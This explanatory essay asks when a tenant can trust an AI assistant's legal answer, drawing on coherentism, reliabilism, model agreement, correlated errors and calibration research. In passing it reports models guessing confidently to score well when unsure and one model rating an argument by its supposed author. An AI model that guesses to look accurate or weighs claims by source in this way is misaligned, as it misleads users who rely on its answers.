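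The tenant can test the assistant's stated reason herself. The assistant told her that she is entitled to 60 days because she has rented for more than a year, so she can start a new conversation and say that she moved in six months ago. If the answer is still 60 days, the length of her tenancy probably did not matter in the way the assistant said it did.

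## Is agreement among answers a sign that they are true?

The tenant could also ask three assistants about her notice period. If all of them answered "60 days", most people would find the agreement reassuring. Coherentism, the view that a claim is justified by fitting together with other claims, offers a reason for this.

C. I. Lewis defined a set of claims as coherent if each becomes more probable when we assume the rest. For example, John is more likely to have been at the scene of a robbery if he owns the type of gun the robber used and put a large sum in the bank the next day. Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, shows that claims can meet this definition without fitting together well. Suppose that in some town all students and nobody else like to party, all people in their eighties and nobody else watch birds, and hardly any students are in their eighties.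 Witnesses describe a murder suspect as a student, a partygoer, an octogenarian and a bird-watcher. Each claim follows from another in the set, so the description meets Lewis's definition, even though the first two claims make the last two unlikely.

Even a better definition of coherence would not answer the two old objections to coherentism. The isolation objection is that claims can be coherent without being connected to the world. Olsson points out that a well-composed novel may be more coherent than reality. The alternative systems objection is that a coherent set of claims may have an equally coherent rival, as when three other assistants all tell the tenant "30 days".

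### Agreeing witnesses

Lewis thought agreement was powerful evidence when it came from independent witnesses, even unreliable ones. So many false stories are possible that witnesses who lie or guess will hardly ever tell the same one. He compared such a coincidence to drawing the only white marble from a very large number of marbles several times in a row.

An example with numbers shows what the argument requires. Suppose a question has ten equally likely answers. Each source gives the right one with probability r, and its mistakes fall evenly on the other nine. Two independent sources can agree because both are right, which has probability r², or because both make the same mistake, which has probability (1 − r)²/9. So

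P(right, given that they agree) = r² / (r² + (1 − r)²/9)

| Sources that agree | Chance that one source alone is right | Chance that the shared answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Two, independent | 30% | 62% |
| Three, independent | 30% | 86% |
| Two, independent | 10% | 10% |
| Two, independent | 5% | 2% |
| Two, but the second copies the first 80% of the time | 30% | 31% |

Sources that are usually wrong can therefore support an answer quite strongly when they agree. But a source that is right 10% of the time does no better than picking one of the ten answers at random, so agreement between two such sources is no evidence for their answer. Below 10%, agreement is evidence against the answer. Copying removes nearly all the benefit of agreement. The sources in the last row agree on the right answer with probability 0.3 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3) ≈ 0.26 and on a wrong one with probability 0.7 × (0.8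 + 0.2 × 0.7/9) ≈ 0.57, so the shared answer is right about 31% of the time.

Laurence BonJour, who wanted coherence alone to justify beliefs, argued in 1985 that the witnesses need no credibility of their own as long as they are independent. Lewis had said that they need a little. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Huemer in 1997 and Olsson in 2002 proved Lewis right, given the usual definitions. If a single report doesn't change the probability of a claim, the witness must be equally likely to make that report whether the claim is true or false. If two such witnesses are independent, the chance that both make the report is also the same either way, so their agreement doesn't change the probability either.

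### Does more coherence mean more truth?

Perhaps coherence is a better sign of truth when the sources are independent and have some credibility. One might then hope that, other things being equal, the more coherent of two sets of reports is always more likely to be true.

To test this, philosophers needed a measure of coherence. One candidate divides the probability that all the claims are true by the probability that at least one is. Two witnesses who say the same thing get the highest possible score, 1, however vague they are. Tomoji Shogenji's measure divides the probability that all the claims are true by what that probability would be if the claims were unrelated. It gives a higher score to two witnesses who both accuse Steve than to two who both accuse "Steve, Martin or David", because agreement on something specific is more striking.

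More striking agreement is not always more likely to be true, however. Suppose each witness to a crime either knows who did it or picks a suspect at random, and two witnesses name the same person. On Shogenji's measure, their agreement scores 10 if there were ten suspects and 2 if there were two. If each witness has a 60% chance of knowing, the person they name is guilty with probability 0.97 when there are ten suspects and 0.94 when there are two. But if each has only a 20% chance of knowing, the probabilities are 0.58 and 0.69, so the less striking agreement is more likely to be true.

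Olsson's general proof from 2005 uses a reversal of this kind to show that no measure that distinguishes degrees of coherence in such cases can guarantee that a more coherent set of claims is more likely to be true. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann had reached a similar result in 2003 without changing the reports' initial probability. They found two sets of three claims where the first is more likely to be true than the second when the witnesses are less reliable, but less likely when they are more reliable. Whichever set a measure ranks higher, that set is less likely to be true at some level of reliability.

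These results show that greater coherence does not guarantee greater probability, but it could still be a useful guide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes computer simulations by Staffan Angere in which the more coherent set was usually also the more probable one, by nearly all the established measures of coherence. Incoherence is also informative. If one assistant's answer is 60 days and another's is 30, the tenant can tell that at least one is wrong without knowing anything about the assistants.

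Poston (2021), in *Coherence & Confirmation*, accepts the theorem about witnesses without credibility but disputes the conclusion that Huemer and Olsson drew from it. The theorem shows that agreement can't help if the individual reports are irrelevant. It does not show that each report must persuade the listener a little before the listener notices that they agree. For example, Poston saw a curious shadow in his son's room one night and dismissed it. A day later the boy, who was about two, said something like "snake" while playing, and a few days after that his six-year-old sister said she saw one. The children often pretended to see animals, so none of these events alone would have changed Poston's mind. Together they led to a search of the room, which turned up a snake.

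A critic can reply that the shadow must have made a snake slightly more likely all along, even if Poston gave it no weight at the time. Otherwise it is hard to see why it should have counted later. But Poston seems right about how people learn from agreement. The tenant may have no opinion about whether three unfamiliar assistants are reliable until they give the same specific answer. Their agreement can then be her first evidence that they are, but it is good evidence only if they didn't all get the answer from the same source.

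### Asking one model again

The cheapest way to look for agreement is to repeat the question. Software usually picks each token partly at random, so a model can answer the same question differently each time. Self-consistency turns this into a method:

1. Ask the model the same question many times, starting afresh each time.
2. Extract the final answer from each response.
3. Return the most common answer.

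Voting in this way often improves accuracy. Many systems also treat the share of responses that agree as a measure of confidence. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested this measure on 265,000 responses that 53 members of a graduate computer science course had collected, 50 for each question they ran. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard four-option science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's responses agreed in 77% of cases. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases.

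The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement less often, in 62% of cases, and when it did, it was wrong 36% of the time. The larger model was more consistent but no more accurate overall. GPT-4.1 dates from early 2025, and newer models do much better on such questions, so the 48% is not a fair estimate for them. But Ding found a similar pattern in a small test of newer Claude models on 48 of the questions. When at least 80% of the responses agreed, Claude Opus 4.7 was wrong 36% of the time and the cheaper Sonnet 4.6 was wrong 20% of the time. A few of the official answers may also be wrong, which would make all the models look worse than they are.

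Some of the agreement depended more on the order of the options than on the science. When Ding shuffled them, GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer kept the same content in only 35% of cases. The models also chose option D less often than the others, whatever it contained.

Agreement was still weakly correlated with accuracy in all twelve comparisons of models, prompts and question sets. Stopping once the responses agreed also saved money, because it cut the number of responses by 60% without increasing errors.

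A model's repeated responses come from the same parameters, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among several independent witnesses. Wittgenstein gave the example of someone who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it says is true. Comparing responses exposes mistakes that vary between them, but a mistake that the model learned in training may appear in every one.

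Self-consistency works best with answers that a program can easily compare, such as letters or numbers. Semantic entropy extends the idea to whole sentences. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) carries it out as follows:

1. Generate five answers to the same question.
2. Use another model to group answers that mean the same thing, which it decides by checking whether each implies the other.
3. Work out the share p of the answers in each group, and compute the entropy, −Σ p log p.

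If all five answers to the tenant are "60 days" in different words, the entropy is 0. If three are 60 days and two are 30, it is about 0.67, which shows her that the model is uncertain.

The method detects uncertainty, so it can miss errors that a model makes confidently. *The Confidence Manifold* tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. When a right answer was compared with a wrong one, the wrong one had higher entropy only 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Models learn these misconceptions from human writing and repeat them confidently.

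How common such errors are depends on how one counts them. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that about 12% of the false answers from Llama-3-8B, a small open model, were identical in all ten responses. The tenant, looking at five matching answers, wants to know instead how often matching answers are wrong. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some sets of questions, nearly half of them were.

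### Asking several models

Different models have different parameters, so they should come closer to Lewis's independent witnesses. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested this on more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). They looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because accurate models agree on many questions by being right. On one leaderboard, the two models chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random mistakes would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

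Shared mistakes can make agreement between weak sources misleading. In the ten-answer example, two sources that were both wrong gave the same answer one time in nine. If a popular misconception raised that to 60%, an answer shared by two sources that are each right 30% of the time would have only a 23% chance of being right, compared with 30% for an answer from one source alone. For sources that are right 80% of the time, agreement would still raise the chance to 96%, provided that they don't tend to fail on the same questions.

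Models tend to fail on the same questions. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 were wrong on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%. Voting could not have produced the right answer to those problems, because no model gave it. A forecast based on how often each pair of models failed together had predicted only 2.3%, so testing models in pairs can underestimate how often a large group will all fail together. Because the 5.2% rests on only 17 problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

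Researchers often use a panel of models to judge other models' answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how many independent votes such a panel is worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine judges count as nine independent votes if the average correlation between their errors is 0, but as only one if it is 1. Kohli's nine judges came from seven model families and had to say whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so they counted as about 2.2 votes. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would count as fewer than 2.6.

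When all nine judges on the panel agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time when they agreed. Unanimity was still informative, since the panel was right on only 72% of all the items. An answer counted as right if it matched the label that most of 100 people had chosen. Those people disagreed on many of the items, so some of the judges' shared errors may have been defensible readings.

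The evidence closest to the tenant's problem comes from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, but a majority vote doesn't identify which one. A vote compares more favorably for someone who doesn't know which model is best. Kohli notes that an earlier study favoring panels compared them with the average judge, which is easier to beat than the best one.

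AI models also tend to make similar errors when they make predictions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. This gap is large, even though the human range comes from earlier research rather than from people answering the same questions, and a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

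Agreement protects against errors that the sources don't share. Comparing the answers of two assistants that have both read the statute can expose a misreading by either one, but it won't show that the page they read is out of date. The tenant would do better to check the answer of an assistant that has read the statute against a housing lawyer's advice or a recent court decision than to ask a fourth assistant.

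She might also look for agreement from a source that would rather disagree. If the landlords' association says that tenants get 60 days, that is better evidence than the same figure from the tenants' association, because landlords would probably prefer a shorter period. AI models sometimes count this kind of mismatch between a claim and its source against the claim. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-6 Sol rated the strength of a national-security argument at 0.64 when it was attributed to the College Republicans and 0.36 when the same text was attributed to the antiwar group CODEPINK. For a civil-rights argument, the attribution made almost no difference. One explanation is that the model marked an argument down when it didn't fit its supposed author. The experiment supports this explanation but can't establish it.

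### Finding contradictions without an answer key

Contradictions prove that something is wrong even when nobody knows the right answer. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, used this to measure errors that two models share:

1. Write pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as the claim that 61 is less than 72 and the claim that it is greater.
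2. Ask both models about each claim separately.
3. Count the pairs for which both models accept both claims.

In every such pair, both models' answers include the same false claim, so the number of such pairs is a minimum for how often the models share an error. Counting them requires no knowledge of arithmetic.

The check misses consistent errors. If both models say that 61 is larger than 72 and deny that it is smaller, they contradict neither themselves nor each other. If the models accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and also accept the true claim in 6 of those 10, the check finds those 6 errors and misses the other 4. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no further analysis of the verdicts alone can detect the missed errors, because the models' answers would be the same if the other claim in a pair were true. Their theorem applies the alternative systems objection to data.

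They tested the method on 15 open models. On three of the five sets of claims, after they corrected for the models' habit of saying yes, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false. The check could prove only 2% to 11% of them false. It also works worst where people might rely on it most, because a model that has learned to answer paired questions consistently will make errors that produce no contradictions.

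Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families did little to stop both from accepting the same false claims. They used small classifiers that judged each claim from a model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, using different families cut the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. How often two models share an error depends on how often each is wrong as well as on how alike they are. If one is wrong 10% of the time and the other 5%, both will be wrong 0.5% of the time if their errors are independent, and at most 5% of the time if they aren't. A more accurate second model may therefore reduce shared errors more than a less similar one.

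### Training a model on its own agreement

Some researchers use coherence to produce training data. Wen and colleagues introduced internal coherence maximization in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025). It is meant for tasks in which people can't supply reliable labels, such as "true" or "false" for a large set of claims. In outline, it works like this:

1. Give every example a provisional label.
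2. For each example, show the model all the other examples with their labels, and measure how probable it then finds this example's label.
3. Add up the logarithms of these probabilities to get a score for the whole set.
4. Change labels in search of a set with a higher score.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) calls the score "mutual predictability". The highest-scoring labels are those that each follow best from the rest. This criterion is close to Lewis's definition of coherence, but it uses the model's predictions instead of objective probabilities. Developers can then train the model on these labels.

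The method has had successes. One test asked for the gender of a blog's author, which language models can guess from the text much better than people can. Wen and colleagues report that labels from people failed to bring out all of the model's ability on this task. In a case like this, the model has already learned a pattern that tracks the truth, and looking for coherent labels helps to find it.

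They also designed a task that the method was bound to fail. They decided that a poem was better if it mentioned the sun, then used the method to label which of two poems was better. The labels were no more accurate than random guessing. Labels that always favor the sun are coherent, but so are labels that follow other tastes, and the method had no way to identify the taste they had chosen. The tenant could face a similar problem. If a model has learned an outdated law thoroughly, "30 days" may fit best with its other answers about leases, and training for coherence could make the mistake harder to correct.

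### Coherent explanations of a success or a failure

Claims can also fit together within one answer, as when a model proposes an action and explains why it should work. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, tested how well such explanations match what happens. In one task, a model tried to speed up programs by giving instructions to the compiler, the software that translates code into a form a computer can run. In the other, it adjusted the settings used to train a neural network. After each attempt, Chacón Sartori recorded whether performance improved and whether the measurements changed as the model's explanation implied.

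| Task | Actions that succeeded | Explanations that matched the measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler tuning | 72% | 41% |
| Hyperparameter tuning | 60% | 90% |

In one compiler run, the model predicted that its changes would reduce how often the processor failed to find data in its fast cache memory. The program became at most about 1.3% faster, but the failure rate stayed between 22.17% and 22.18%, so something else had caused the improvement. In a hyperparameter run, the model correctly identified a new training method as the cause of unstable training. It then tried a standard remedy, and the network's error on test data rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

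Chacón Sartori argues that coherence hides both kinds of failure, since the explanations sounded equally sensible in each. The compiler results support this well. But the experiment treated coherence as constant rather than measuring it, because the required output format made the model connect an observation, a hypothesis and an action every time. It therefore can't show whether more coherent explanations are more or less accurate. The experiment also used only two tasks, which differed in more than how much the model could observe. For example, the model had 12 possible actions in one and 24 in the other. An explanation could also count as correct because a measurement happened to move the right way, and Chacón Sartori puts the uncertainty in these scores at 10 to 15 percentage points.

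The hyperparameter results don't establish the paper's further conclusion that the model's actions weren't properly based on its explanations. A treatment can fail even when a doctor chose it because of a correct diagnosis. The model chose a remedy that engineers do use against unstable training, so its diagnosis may well have led to that choice.

### Recommendations with no known right answer

Many questions that people put to AI systems have no answer key and perhaps no single right answer. Should the tenant reply to her landlord by email or by certified letter? Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, propose a "reliance certificate" for such cases. It records how far a recommendation survives changes to the question, in four rounds of tests:

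1. Repeat the original question.
2. Change details that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the two options.
3. Make the situation more specific, for example by adding that the reply is due tomorrow.
4. Broaden the situation or move to a related one, such as any formal notice to a landlord.

A recommendation is labeled "No Warrant" if it changes in either of the first two rounds, "Conditional Warrant" if it first changes in the third, "Basic Warrant" if it changes only in the fourth, and "Strong Warrant" if it never changes. Suppose the assistant recommends a certified letter, then switches to email when the tenant adds that the reply is due tomorrow. Its advice would get "Conditional Warrant", and from that label she would know to check her deadline before following it.

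Since nobody can look up the correct label for a recommendation, Vardi and Sedoc checked whether the certificate behaved as a good measure should. Experts had sorted 40 questions in advance by how widely a recommendation ought to hold. For all six models tested, the average label never fell as the experts' category rose, and the trend was statistically significant for five. On another 100 questions, people also tended to agree more on recommendations with stronger labels, and the link was statistically significant for six of seven models.

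The certificate provides stronger evidence when a model's advice fails than when it passes. Advice that flips when the two options change places is plainly a poor guide. Passing shows that the model keeps giving the same advice, and the comparison with human opinion only adds another kind of agreement. A model that has learned a widespread belief that only certified letters count as notice might earn "Strong Warrant" for recommending one, even in a state whose law accepts email.

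## When is a good track record enough?

The tenant can also ask how often the assistant has been right. To find out, someone has to collect its past answers and compare each one with the law. The resulting track record measures the reliability that Goldman's theory requires, but it can include too few answers, be out of date or cover the wrong kind of question.

Laurence BonJour's best-known objection to reliabilism shows why the measurement matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) describes his character Norman, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence for or against having it. One day Norman finds himself believing that the President is in New York. The belief doesn't seem justified, even though a reliable process produced it. Goldman later suggested that people judge such cases by consulting mental lists of processes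 they have found reliable or unreliable, and that clairvoyance resembles those on the unreliable list. That explains the reaction to Norman without showing that it is correct. A tenant who trusts an excellent assistant that nobody has tested is in much the same position as Norman, and a good track record would give her the evidence he lacks.

A track record also gives her evidence about future results. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) quotes Goldman's comparison with an espresso machine. A good cup makes it more likely that tomorrow's will be good too if it came from a reliable machine, but not if it was a lucky cup from a bad one.

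### How much a clean record shows

Suppose testers ask the assistant 300 questions and it answers them all correctly. If its true error rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, and a higher error rate would make it even less likely. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, after n answers without an error, they can say with the same confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. To show that it is below 0.1%, they would need about 3,000 answers without an error.

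The calculation assumes that the 300 questions are a random sample of the questions people will ask. If only six of them concerned notice periods, those six put the error rate for notice periods below 39%, since 1 − 0.05^(1/6) ≈ 0.39. The other 294 answers help the tenant only if accuracy on them tends to go with accuracy on notice periods. Repetition also weakens the result. If the testers wrote 30 questions and asked each in ten wordings, the 300 answers may be little more informative than 30, which would put the upper limit on the error rate nearer 10%.

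### Justifying an output from outside

Durán and Formanek first applied Goldman's theory to computer simulations, which run through far too many steps for anyone to check. They called the result computational reliabilism. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends it to machine learning and contrasts two definitions of when a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output:

1. **Transparency.** Someone has shown, directly or indirectly, the path by which the algorithm reached the output, and the person has reasons to believe that this was the path.
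2. **Computational reliabilism.** A reliable algorithm produced the output. A reliable algorithm gives true outputs most of the time, and to achieve this its makers must have specified, coded and maintained it with the help of "reliability indicators".

The first definition requires a faithful explanation, which language models often fail to give. The second needs no explanation of the individual output. Durán sorts the indicators into three kinds:

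- **Technical performance** includes error rates, tests on new data, the way engineers collected the data, and whether similar methods have worked before.
- **Scientific practice** concerns whether the algorithm uses established concepts and theories, and whether people who know the subject helped to build it.
- **The social construction of reliability** covers the debates, trials and replications through which a community comes to accept or reject the outputs.

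In 2020, researchers used a system from BenevolentAI to look for drugs that might help against COVID-19, and it pointed to baricitinib, an arthritis drug. The first kind of indicator was the good track record of the system's search method. The second was the map of known relations between genes, diseases and drugs that the system drew on. The third kind became relevant when other doctors warned that baricitinib could weaken the body's defenses against viruses and harm patients with poor immunity. The researchers accepted that limit, and further laboratory tests supported the drug.

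Durán therefore asks for more than a track record. He regards reliability as a tendency to be right over an appropriate range of cases, including ones that have not come up yet, and past success is only one sign of it. This makes sense for AI assistants, because developers update them often. A newly released version has no record of its own, but its makers' methods and its predecessor's record still give some grounds for trusting or distrusting it.

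One of the three problems Alvarado (2024) names in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* is how an indicator gives credit to an algorithm and how that credit passes to a particular output. Durán openly leaves the nature of this "reliability-conferring property" unexplained. An assistant could have careful engineers, expert advisers and satisfied users and still be wrong about notice periods, so the indicators can't replace a count of how often its answers on that subject are right.

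Alvarado also doubts that justification can ignore a system's internal features. Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* itself mentions a program that told huskies from wolves by detecting snow in the background. If all the test photos of wolves had snow in them, the program would have an excellent record. An explanation of what it was responding to would expose the problem, which more testing on similar photos would miss.

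Alvarado's third problem concerns errors in opaque systems. If nobody knows why the assistant got one notice period wrong, there is no way to tell which of its other answers have the same fault.

Durán and Formanek point out that a method for establishing reliability may itself be unreliable, as when a simulation depends on a random-number generator whose numbers aren't random. They therefore ask researchers to justify their indicators of reliability too, which Goldman's theory does not require. They admit that they can't say where this regress ends.

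### A face classifier with a score of 0.954

In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 ID photos. About 1,120 showed people with no criminal convictions, and the rest showed people who had been convicted or were wanted by the police. The network learned to distinguish the two groups by their faces and scored 0.954 on a standard measure. Wu and Zhang announced a "law of normality for faces of non-criminals".

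Durán takes the score to mean that the network classified about 95% of the faces correctly, but it is the area under a curve. The curve shows how many criminals the network catches and how many other people it wrongly flags as one lowers the threshold for flagging someone. The area equals the chance that the network rates a random photo from the criminal group higher than a random photo from the other group.

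The difference would matter to anyone using the network. A classifier with this score might flag 88% of people with convictions and 12% of everyone else. In a town of 10,000 people, 100 of whom have convictions, it would flag 88 of them and 1,188 others, so about 93% of the people it flagged would have no conviction.

Wu and Zhang retrained the network with randomly assigned labels to check whether it had merely memorized its photos. Its accuracy fell to 48%, about what guessing would give. So the two sets of photos differed in some way the network could detect. But the difference might have been in facial expressions, how the photos were taken, or which people the police tend to arrest.

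Durán concludes that the network's outputs justified no belief about who is a criminal. The network met some technical standards but had no connection to anything researchers know about crime, which depends on laws and social conditions. He uses the case to argue that accuracy is not enough for reliability. A reliabilist with a simpler view could reach the same conclusion because the network had a good record at a different task, sorting those photos into two groups. No one had tested whether it could identify criminals among people in general.

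A medical example that Durán takes from Caruana and colleagues has the same structure. A neural network predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were at low risk. The prediction was statistically accurate because hospitals had given such patients more intensive care. But doctors deciding whom to admit want to know how patients would fare with the same care as everyone else, and the network had no track record on that question.

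### Which past answers count?

The assistant's answer to the tenant belongs to many classes at once. Suppose that testers had found the following:

| Class of past questions | Answers checked | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 10,000 | 96% |
| Legal questions | 800 | 90% |
| Notice periods in any state | 60 | 95% |
| Notice periods in her state | 4 | 50% |

All four figures are correct, and each describes the process that produced "60 days". Philosophers call the problem of choosing between them the generality problem. Narrowing the class removes questions unlike hers, but it can leave too few answers to estimate reliability well. The narrowest class contains only the answer she received, so its reliability is either 100% or 0%. Reliabilism would then count every true belief as justified and every false one as unjustified.

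Buijsman, whom Durán quotes, argues that reliabilists need a way to determine the range of cases over which they measure a process. On his approach, the process can still be "believing what this assistant says", but only cases close to the actual one count. Their inputs must be close, and so must either the system's output or the correct output. For the tenant, that means similar questions about leases, including those the assistant answered with "60 days" and those it should have answered that way. Leaving out the second group would hide the times it missed a 60-day rule.

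In 2018 Buolamwini and Gebru tested commercial programs that guessed people's gender from photos. The error rate was at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men but as high as 34.7% for darker-skinned women, so an average over all faces would have been misleading about both groups.

However, the range can't be chosen just because the process does well there. Someone who multiplies numbers by adding them gets 2 × 2 right, so their record would be perfect on a range containing only that problem. Buijsman's range has to be wide enough to exclude such flukes and narrow enough to leave out irrelevant cases, and nobody has a formula for choosing it. For the tenant, the best choice is probably notice periods in any state, with some extra caution because of the two errors in her own state.

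Statisticians know a close relative of this difficulty as the reference class problem. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, discuss a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 10 paid. Nine of the 10 Boy Scouts there paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian Boy Scout. The chance that he sneaked in seems to be 99% if we think of him as a spectator, 33% as a Canadian and 10% as a Scout. (As it happens, these numbers do settle the matter. Nine Scouts and two Canadians make 11, but only 10 people paid, so one of them must have been both, and that was Alfred. If 20 people had paid, we couldn't tell.)

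Roth and Tolbert accept that data can't solve the problem for one person. But they show that it shrinks when a model makes many predictions. Suppose two programs estimate how likely each of an assistant's answers is to be right:

1. Collect the answers for which program A gives a clearly higher probability than program B. Say that A's estimates for this group average 90% and B's average 70%.
2. Check a sample of these answers. Say that 72% turn out to be right.
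3. A was too optimistic about the group by 18 points, so lower its estimates there by that amount. This is certain to reduce its average squared error.
4. Repeat, also using the answers for which B gives the higher probability, until the two programs rarely disagree by much.

Since the programs differ by 20 points on the group, at least one must be off by 10 or more, whatever the true figure is. Each correction reduces the error, which can't fall below zero, so the procedure must end. In an example that ignores constant factors, Roth and Tolbert estimate that about 34,000 cases with known outcomes would bring two reasonably good models within 5 points of each other on 95% of cases.

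This answers the worry that equally good models might contradict each other about large numbers of people. It helps a company deciding how far to trust an assistant's answers overall more than it helps the tenant, who has only one lease. The two programs may come to agree that her answer has a 72% chance of being right, but that figure still describes a group of answers that includes hers.

### Good scores on one test, worse on another

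People can measure how well a track record on one class of questions carries over to another, and it often carries over poorly. Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, tested a program that recognizes objects in photos. It identified vehicles perfectly in their usual positions, but when the vehicles were rotated, it misidentified them in 97% of the possible poses. It mistook an overturned school bus for a snowplow, for example. A test that used only ordinary photos of vehicles would not have revealed these errors.

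Records also go out of date. Programs that predicted demand for products worked well until the COVID-19 pandemic, when people suddenly bought far more hand gel and face masks, as Heaven describes in *Our weird behavior during the pandemic is messing with AI models* (2020). Fraud-detection programs had treated a sudden purchase of garden equipment as suspicious, but during the pandemic such purchases were no longer much evidence of fraud. An assistant's record on notice periods could go out of date just as quickly if several legislatures changed their housing laws.

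The system that testers measured may also differ from the one in use. People use a model together with its instructions, search tools and filters, and testers may have left some of these out.

A good track record in one country may not hold in another. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, was reportedly successful in the United States. In South Korea and Denmark, according to Durán, only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to what local doctors thought best. Some of the disagreement may have reflected differences in medical practice rather than mistakes by the program, but a hospital in Seoul still could not rely on the American record.

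### Confidence that matches the record

A record would help the tenant more if it told her which answers to doubt. Some systems state how confident they are, and calibration is the match between that confidence and how often they are right. To measure it, testers group answers by stated confidence and count the correct ones in each group. Here is an invented example with 1,000 answers:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
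|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 500 | 450 | 90% | 5 points |
| 80% | 300 | 210 | 70% | 10 points |
| 60% | 200 | 120 | 60% | 0 points |

Weighting each gap by its number of answers gives an average of (500 × 5 + 300 × 10 + 200 × 0) / 1,000 = 5.5 points. This assistant is somewhat overconfident, but its confidence is still useful because answers given with higher confidence are right more often.

Good calibration alone doesn't make an assistant informative. This one is right 78% of the time, so if it attached "78% confident" to every answer, it would be perfectly calibrated, but the tenant couldn't tell which answers to check. Averages can also hide poor accuracy on a particular subject. Suppose 50 of the 500 answers in the first row concerned notice periods, as the tenant's question does, and only 30 of those were right. The other 450 answers would then be right 93% of the time, close to the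 stated 95%, while those about notice periods would be right only 60% of the time. Computer scientists therefore developed multicalibration, which requires predictions to match outcomes within every group on a chosen list. Roth and Tolbert's procedure builds on it, using the groups on which two models disagree.

Training can make calibration worse. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that GPT-4's probabilities for multiple-choice answers matched its accuracy closely before the company trained it to be a helpful assistant, and much less closely afterwards. The way people score tests may encourage overconfidence as well. In *Why language models hallucinate* (September 2025), OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

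| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

Ranking the models by their share of right answers would put o4-mini first, although it was wrong almost three times as often. Someone who acts on every answer would be much better off with the other model. Both models are old now, and these questions were deliberately hard, so the figures are weak evidence about today's assistants. But guessing when unsure can still only improve a model's score on a test that doesn't penalize errors.

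### Rare but gross errors

Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science, argued in a 2020 talk that one sufficiently serious error can show that a system is no basis for knowledge, even if it hardly changes the error rate. Durán reports the argument and illustrates it with the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds after its launch in 1996. Its engineers had reused guidance software that had worked well on Ariane 4, but the new rocket's horizontal speed produced a number too large for the 16 bits of memory the program set aside for it.

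Durán's reply depends on where the error came from:

- It may have been a random glitch. If so, it should not return when someone runs the program again under the same conditions, and the program can keep its good name.
- Conditions may have changed, as when people began wearing masks and face-recognition programs failed. Users should then suspend their trust until the old conditions return or engineers adapt the program.
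- People may have trusted the program on the wrong basis, as with the face classifier. They then have to replace that basis with a better one.
- People may have overlooked something. NarxCare, a program that scores patients' risk of misusing drugs, flagged a woman because prescriptions for her pets were under her name. Durán wants doctors and researchers to scrutinize serious outputs like this and overrule them if necessary.

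The first test works badly for language models because their answers vary from run to run. A mistake that appears once in 1,000 runs will probably not recur on a second try, but it is still a normal product of the system, and some users will receive it. The other three replies are sensible, but they cover what to do after a failure.

An ordinary test gives little warning of rare gross errors. If an assistant makes a gross error once in 10,000 answers, a test with 300 questions has a 97% chance of missing it (0.9999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.97). If people ask the assistant a million such questions a day, it will make about 100 gross errors a day.

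One way to judge a track record is to weight errors by the harm they do. Suppose assistant A is wrong in 2% of its answers and each error costs the user $50, while assistant B is wrong in 0.1% but each error costs $20,000 because it leads to an eviction. Errors then cost an average of $1 per answer for A and $20 for B, so by this measure A is the better choice even though it is wrong more often.

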